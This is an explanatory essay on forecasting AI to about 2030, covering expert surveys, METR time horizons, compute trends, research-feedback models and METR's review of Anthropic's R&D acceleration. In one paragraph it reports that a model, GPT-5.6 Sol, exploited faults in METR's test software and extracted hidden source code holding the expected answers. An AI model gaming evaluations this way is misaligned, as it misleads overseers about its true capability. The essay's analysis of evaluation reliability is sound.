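# Forecasting AI over the next two to five years and choosing what to commit to

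## What a forecast over two to five years has to settle

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, how widely people will use them, and what will change as a result. Most of it now concerns general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which companies train on very large amounts of text. These systems can write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Forecasters survey AI researchers, extend measured trends, model the supply of computing power, or run prediction platforms that score each participant's probabilities once the outcome is known. Much of this work has concerned the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.

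Someone choosing a degree, hiring a team or writing a procurement rule at the end of 2026 needs a nearer-term forecast, to roughly 2029–2031. Over that period, the date of AGI matters less than several smaller questions, and the first step is to define them precisely.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives a probability or range for a defined future event or quantity, with a date. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, and has no probability by itself. A plan is a set of intended actions, and may rest on several scenarios.

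Readers often mistake vivid scenarios for forecasts. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for 2030, from a slowdown to a runaway acceleration, and warns in its foreword that they are not predictions. The office chose not to estimate their likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Giving each one a 20% probability would therefore be a mistake, because the scenarios overlap and probabilities should only be made to sum to 100% across outcomes that exclude one another.

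A forecast also has to distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. An insurer pricing car accidents faces risk, because the outcomes are familiar and past frequencies give defensible probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of outcomes. Next year's output of AI chips is close to an ordinary risk, while AI's effect on the speed of AI research is much nearer to deep uncertainty. The Government Office for Science holds that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That seems too strong for a horizon of a few years, because evidence even about AI's effect on research will arrive before 2030. Still, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking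 at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. A probability for such a question is a judgement, so it helps to check whether a different judgement would change the decision.

### Capability, adoption and effect

"When will AI do legal work?" contains at least three questions. Capability is what AI systems can do, adoption is how far people use them, and effect is what that use changes in output, jobs and society. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same division, and they date capability from when the first system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right, because the researcher is predicting capability and the economist is predicting effect.

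How long the gaps last is much less certain. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software spreads over networks and computers that people already have. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the historical lags will hold. But the ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, whereas the factory figure measures what happened after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods.

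*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains one of the few explicit estimates of the gap between when AI can do a job and when it does. The writer gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than three years after it reaches that level, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. These are one person's judgements, but separating the two estimates is useful because a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

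The effects of AI also may not match how widely it is adopted. In 2023 the Government Office for Science treated job losses as part of adoption, but for the 2026 edition it separated them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how that use affects employment. A firm may give every employee an AI assistant without cutting any jobs. AI can also do harm before it is widely adopted, for example if one hostile group gets a system that can find flaws in critical software.

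### How definitions move the date

The best-known survey in the field shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reported a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later.

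Most of the 69-year difference probably reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the lag between capability and adoption, writing that the later date requires economic deployment, but both questions concern capability. AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, and the instructions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also perform every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the two questions went to different participants, so no individual had to reconcile the answers.

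The RAND review contains another error of this kind. One chapter gives the every-task question the wording of an older survey, about machines that can carry out "most human professions". Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text, and that the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Whatever caused the two errors, they are a reason to check the original questionnaire before using a date.

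The year 2047 is when an averaged curve crosses 50%, so the middle respondent did not necessarily answer 2047. AI Impacts turned 1,714 answers into individual curves and averaged them. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities, a difference that can move the result by ten to fifteen years. A later AI Impacts reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the task and occupation questions and recommends quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single median.

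AI Impacts has since published a newer round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the survey's dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The date for every task is five years earlier than in the previous round, but the gap between the two dates is still 56 years. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so the newest large survey predates all the models of 2025 and 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied. The survey team also suspects that it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that supplied the mailing list.

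Prediction platforms give earlier dates, and definitions explain part of that too. In early 2026, the community median for AGI on Metaculus was about 2033. A platform has to name a test that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such a test is usually narrower than the broad idea it stands for, and so easier to pass.

### Why the near horizon is a different problem

Companies have already begun building much of the equipment that will train and run the AI systems of 2028. According to the Government Office for Science, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Large data centres take so long to finish that today's construction is a useful guide to the computing power that will be available in two years.

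Extrapolating a trend is also safer over a short period, because an error in the estimated growth rate has less time to compound. Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months, but a forecaster believes it doubles every 18. After three years, the quantity has grown eightfold and the forecast is fourfold, too low by a factor of two. After fifteen years, it has grown 32,768-fold and the forecast is 1,024-fold, too low by a factor of 32.

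Individual abilities are harder to predict than average performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues, gives the example of adding large numbers. Models' performance jumped when users prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually with model size. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Even when a smooth overall trend predicts general progress well, it can be a poor guide to the month in which a particular ability appears.

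Institutions move slowly, which limits these advantages. British officials, for example, developed the government's first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. Sarma and colleagues recount that four leading developers each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. A school, ministry or hospital that waits for a settled answer about 2029 will spend most of the years until then waiting, so a short-range forecast has to be usable while it is still uncertain.

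### What a single date hides

Forecasts of when something will happen are usually skewed. The event cannot occur in the past, but it can come very late or never, so the probabilities bunch in the near years and have a long tail. The invented numbers below describe one forecaster's beliefs about the year in which some AI milestone first occurs.

| Period | Chance that it occurs in this period | Chance that it has occurred by the end |
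|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032–2035 | 12% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 85% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | – |

The mode, the most probable year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. An interval is a range with a stated probability. The middle half of this distribution runs from 2028 to 2035, and the middle 80% runs from the end of 2027 to some point after 2045. The distribution has no mean because it assigns some probability to "never".

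This forecaster could truthfully tell a journalist that 2028 is the most likely year while also holding a 70% chance that the milestone comes later than 2028 or not at all. Giving the median year, 2030, wouldn't be enough either. A second forecaster who gives 30% to 2029, 40% to 2030 and 30% to 2031 would have the same median but see no chance of the milestone by the end of 2028, compared with the first forecaster's 30%. That difference matters for a decision due in 2028, and it can't be seen from the median alone.

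Real forecasts spread their probability unevenly over many years. *My AI Opinions* gives probabilities of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the second quarter of the probability takes seven years to accumulate and the third takes 11. Grace and colleagues are best known for reporting a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they also reported a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% figure was the relevant one for anyone planning to 2030, though headlines rarely mentioned it.

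### What a time horizon measures

Near-term forecasts of AI capability rely heavily on the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then runs an AI model on the same tasks. The model usually completes the short tasks and fails the long ones. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve passes 50%.

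A simplified form of the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, an illustrative value, the chance is 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

According to the Government Office for Science's summary, the 50% horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These times measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over a person's working day. The office cautions that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in other fields.

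A model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its stated time horizon, which may be tolerable if the results are easy to check but ruinous otherwise. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and failures are independent and go uncorrected, a model that succeeds at each task half the time will finish about 3% of projects. At 80% per task, it will finish about 33%. METR's tasks also need clear instructions and a way to score the result, and much office work has neither. Time horizon estimates become unreliable near or beyond the length of the longest task tested. A rising time horizon is good evidence about capability in software, but by itself it is weak evidence about adoption and even weaker evidence about effect.

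### Writing a question that can be settled

A usable forecasting question needs an event, a threshold, a date and a source that will be used to settle it. "Will AI replace programmers by 2030?" has no threshold or source, so two people could agree on what had happened by 2030 and still disagree about the answer. The examples below give one question for each target, with illustrative thresholds.

| Target | Event | Threshold | Date | Source that settles it |
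|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR publishes an 80% time horizon for any AI model | At least 40 hours | By 31 December 2028 | METR's public results page |
| Adoption | American workers use generative AI in their jobs | At least 18% of all work hours | During 2030 | A repeated national survey of workers, named in advance |
| Effect | Employment of software developers in the United States falls | At least 20% below the 2025 figure | Annual figure for 2029 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |

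The adoption threshold comes from a disagreement between experts and the public. Portfolio reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Before anyone can settle the question, whoever writes it has to decide whether an hour counts if the worker consulted a chatbot once, and pick a survey that counts hours the same way.

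The employment question has a different weakness. A recession could push the number of employed developers below the threshold even if AI had no effect, so the result would not identify the cause. A forecaster who cares about the cause can add a second question, such as whether employment falls much further in occupations that use AI heavily than in similar ones that do not.

Forecasts meant to inform a decision often also need to be conditional on the action taken. Sarma and colleagues remark that a decision-maker can know an event has a 20% chance and still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A college deciding whether to rewrite a course could ask how likely its graduates are to find work within six months if it does and if it doesn't, since only the difference between the two probabilities bears on the choice.

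The question should also include a rule for what happens if the source fails. METR might stop publishing, or its longest tasks might prove too short to establish a 40-hour horizon. The rule can void the question, or name a substitute measure and a person to apply it. Without such a rule, a missing measurement can be counted as a "no", even though the systems may have already passed the threshold.

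## Projecting the measured trends to 2028 and beyond

The simplest way to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2028 is to extend the past trend. The forecaster picks a measure, takes its latest value, estimates how fast it has been growing and assumes that the growth continues. Each step involves a choice, and for AI the most important by far is how many past years to include when estimating growth.

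### A worked projection

A quantity that doubles at a steady rate follows H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d), where H0 is the starting value, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time. The exponent t/d is the number of doublings.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. December 2028 is 31 months later. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it doubles 4.4 times by then and reaches about 67 hours.

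The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure and covered models released since 2019. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set in January, it also fitted the trend over shorter periods and found doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the present doubling time is 4 months and Eli Lifland estimates 4.5, down from 5.5.

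| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Growth per year | 80% horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 67 hours |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | about 460 hours |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 4 months | 8-fold | about 670 hours |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 4,800 hours |

A 67-hour task would take one engineer less than two working weeks, and a 4,800-hour task would take more than two years. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people cannot easily split up and do in parallel, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

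METR fitted its doubling times to 50% horizons, and the projection applies them to the 80% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, supports this by describing the two trends as very similar.

The starting value affects the projections less than the doubling time does. The best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April, less than three weeks before the Mythos result. Starting from 1.5 hours would roughly halve every figure in the last column, whereas shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 89 days multiplies the result by about 70.

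### Choosing the fitting window

The projection depends more on the fitting window, the period whose data the forecaster uses to estimate growth, than on statistical noise. METR's estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024 come from the same set of measurements but lead to very different projections. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the horizon in December 2028 between about 180 and 1,400 hours. That is an eightfold range, compared with a seventyfold range across fitting windows.

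The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. METR's January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

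A trend fitted to a long period averages over several changes in how companies build models, so a single release has little influence on it. A trend fitted to a short period is better if a recent change will last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever succeeds, may be such a change. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. If companies gained mainly by moving computing power into this training, the faster pace may be temporary, because they can make that move only once. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, the faster pace could last or increase.

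Trends fitted to short windows are also unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit to all models since 2024 gave 109 days on its old task set and 89 on the new one. Differences in method may explain some of the drop, but a few releases in late 2025 clearly had a lot of influence. The fit to models since 2023 has been more stable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it was about 129 days in October 2026, almost unchanged from January, though METR had published no time horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5.

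Some doublings are much easier than others, although METR's chart gives them all the same vertical distance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so models crossed the easy stretch in the early part of the two short windows, which is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure in particular.

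A doubling time of about 130 days is the best central estimate because it changed little when METR added early-2026 models and is close to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's judgements. Using the seven-month and 89-day figures instead shows how much the projection could change.

### From a projection to a range

Rearranging the formula gives the doubling time needed to reach a threshold H, which is the available time divided by the number of doublings, log2(H/H0). Reaching 40 hours by December 2028 takes 3.7 doublings in 31 months, or one every 8.4 months. All the fitted trends are faster than that, so anyone forecasting the 40-hour threshold can ignore the dispute about windows and concentrate on whether growth will slow sharply. Reaching 1,000 hours by the same date would take a doubling every 3.7 months, and that forecast does depend on which window is used.

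*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of turning competing trends into a distribution. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, a new model's estimated horizon was already about 12 hours, and she thought even this forecast was too cautious.

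For the 80% horizon in December 2028, an illustrative range in the same style has a median near 400 hours and an 80% interval from 30 to 3,000 hours. The lower end is below the projection based on a seven-month doubling time because growth could be slower than even its long-run pace. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months, the horizon would reach only about 14 hours.

Experts' forecasts for the years after 2026 imply slower growth than any of these trends. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Growth to that level from the panel's starting point of 1.5 hours means one doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027, but the median expert gave an 8-hour horizon even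 odds of arriving by 2030. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028. Either the experts expected a marked slowdown after 2026 or they did not check the two answers against each other. The Mythos result, published three days before the survey closed, was already close to the experts' year-end figure.

After 2028, the time horizon stops being a useful unit. The seven-month trend reaches about 720 hours by December 2030, and the 89-day trend reaches about 1.4 million hours, roughly 700 years of one person's work. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, and few real projects would fit METR's definition of a task. For 2030 and later, it makes more sense to forecast whether systems can do a specific kind of project.

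### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index grows more evenly. It is compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, into a single score. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Over 31 months, those rates would add 36 and 42 points.

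This range looks far narrower than the one for time horizons, partly because the index grows by adding points while the time horizon grows by multiplying. Suppose, for illustration, that the index gains 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles three times, as Kokotajlo's estimate implies. Each doubling then corresponds to nearly 5 points, and the 6-point gap between the two projections corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in task length. Both rates also come from recent periods, so neither reflects the longer-run trend. The index is a good check on whether overall progress is speeding up or slowing down, but a score 40 points higher does not indicate which jobs a system could do.

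There is already one sign of faster growth. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes models Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. If the acceleration is real and other companies share it, Epoch's public index should rise faster during 2027 as such models reach customers.

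### Where the time horizon stops working

METR has warned on its results page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. In a March 2026 review of its own modelling, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. It estimated the rest, and its analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

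With so few hard tasks, results on easy ones can distort the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Those failures made METR's fitted curve shallower, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. When METR recalculated the curve as if the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon to about 7 hours, largely because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well.

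Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test software more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

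The 80% starting value of about 3 hours is more reliable, because METR has many tasks around that length. But the 80% horizon would pass 16 hours in early 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in autumn 2027 if it doubled every seven months. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends on tests that METR's set did not include when the projection began.

METR published new tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models on skills relevant to AI research that are, in the words of its full title, "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required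 judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters should start a new projection from these results rather than extend the old one, because the January revision showed that changing the tasks can change the growth rate.

Results from ordinary work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four percentages suggests that the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over 2 hours, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because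 it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and because OpenAI's staff may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

Even so, it is consistent with Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. The 50% and 80% horizons may rise together on METR's tidy tasks but diverge in real work. If so, a projection of 400 hours for 2028 would apply to the kinds of task METR tests but greatly overstate the length of task an employer could delegate without checking the result.

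### The inputs behind the trend

Trends in capability will continue only if companies can keep supplying the inputs behind them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that they can. Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, and the computing clusters needed would cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI found no compelling reason that growth must stop before 2030. It listed the most likely causes of a departure from the trend as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

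| Input | Growth per year, according to Epoch AI | How a shortage would first show |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5 times | New flagship models with no larger training runs |
| Installed AI chips | 2.3 times | Longer delivery times and higher rental prices |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1 times | Finished data centres waiting for electricity |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Progress mainly where software can check the answers |
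| Revenue of AI companies | 3 times | Cuts to planned spending on data centres |

The difference in growth between the first two rows cannot last, because training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only if each large training run uses a bigger share of that stock or runs for longer. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If training compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030 while the stock grows 64-fold, and runs stay the same length, that share would reach about 13% by 2028 and nearly 40% by 2030. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so on these figures chips would become the tightest physical limit towards the end of the decade. This limit includes memory chips, because AI processors cannot work without fast memory beside them.

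A shortage of chips in 2028 would have only a moderate effect on the projection for that year. If the time horizon is doubling every four months and its growth depends entirely on training compute, a slowdown in compute growth from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year at the end of 2027 would lengthen the doubling time to about seven months. The horizon in December 2028 would then be about 265 hours instead of 670. That difference is smaller than the one between the fits since 2023 and since 2024, but it would widen every year afterwards.

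Funding could run short sooner, because companies must spend for years before they see a return. But revenue at at least one company has grown faster than the threefold a year that Epoch AI projected. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had continued to grow tenfold a year, past $10 billion. Heavy use of AI also competes with training for chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September.

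In its examination of Anthropic, the most direct check on the physical inputs, METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration. But according to Infobae, METR had little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, having changed its mind several times during the work, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

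A shortage of training data may already be limiting some kinds of progress. High-quality human text is becoming scarce, and Epoch AI expects companies to fill the gap partly with synthetic data, which models generate. This works best for code and mathematics, where software can reject wrong answers. Nobody has a similarly easy way to check whether a research direction was well chosen, and models lagged on that kind of work in METR's November results. Other explanations are possible, but this pattern is consistent with a shortage of useful training data, which more chips would not necessarily fix.

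## Whether AI speeds up its own development and how fast it is adopted

A projection with a fixed doubling time assumes that AI research keeps its present pace. But AI systems could speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process called research feedback. Even a forecaster who predicts capability correctly must also judge whether employers will adopt the new systems within months or over decades. Disagreement about these two questions accounts for much of the difference between forecasts of little change by 2030 and forecasts of dramatic change.

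### A simple model of research feedback

A short growth model shows when feedback would make progress accelerate. Let S be software capability, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed amount of hardware. Let R be research input, the total effort that goes into improving the software. Then

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace rises with more research input. With λ = 0.5, four times the input only doubles the pace, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. With β = 0.5, software that is four times as capable improves at half the pace for the same input.

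While people do the research, research input R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. If AI systems do the research, software that is twice as capable does twice as much research on the same hardware, so R rises in proportion to software capability S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

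The table works through three illustrative cases. In each, software capability takes one year to double the first time.

| λ − β | Growth after 2 years | Growth after 3 years | Growth after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8-fold | 16-fold | 103-fold |
| 0 | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| −0.3 | 3.5-fold | 5.8-fold | 8.9-fold |

When λ − β is 0.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite after 64 months. Real capability can't become infinite, so something the model omits, such as a shortage of chips, would slow growth first. The early years matter more for forecasting. After two years, capability in the fastest case is only about a third higher than in the slowest, a gap that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. After four years, it is more than ten times higher.

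Past growth gives a rough estimate of the ratio of the exponents, λ/β. When S and R both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. If software capability had tripled every year while research input doubled, the ratio would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and fully automated research would accelerate. If research input had quadrupled instead, the ratio would be about 0.8, and fully automated research would not accelerate. Research input can mean staff, salaries or the computing power spent on experiments. These grow at different rates, so two careful people can get estimates on opposite sides of 1 by choosing different measures.

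### What weakens the loop

AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, because researchers have to test each new training method on a model. Suppose that R = L^α · C^(1−α), where L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments and α is labour's share. If AI labour grows in proportion to S while compute stays fixed, progress accelerates only if αλ exceeds β. With α = 0.5, a λ/β ratio of 1.6 falls to an effective 0.8, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. If every useful experiment needs some minimum amount of compute, adding more AI researchers eventually stops speeding up research.

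Compute will grow over the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that the number of installed AI chips grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. Growth at that rate would help AI keep speeding up its own development, though customers will also want many of those chips.

Experiments that take a fixed time impose a different limit. Suppose a company needs 12 months to produce a new model, including three for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the company would still need three months per model, so it could produce models at most four times as fast. More generally, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k, the whole job gets done 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

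Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises a September report in which OpenAI wrote that tasks resistant to automation could hold back progress as they fill more of researchers' time. OpenAI also expected compute to matter more as other bottlenecks eased. It reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but it had given its researchers both more compute and better agents over that period, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

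### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

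The headline is based mainly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, but that figure varies with the method used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this number may be lower because the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. For forecasting the industry, 1.4 is probably the better figure to use.

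METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI use alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its previous level. The measured growth in the index deserves much more trust than this guess about its cause. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom contributed on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

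Employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if staff work 12 times as fast on 55% of what it takes to improve a model, and no faster on the rest, the company improves the model about twice as fast.

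When AI makes labour plentiful, people also tend to use it on less valuable work. In METR's May survey of AI use (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. These gains are large but do not amount to explosive growth. Looking back, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027.

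Outsiders cannot check METR's assessment because Anthropic cut so much of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. Mother Jones adds that one METR co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

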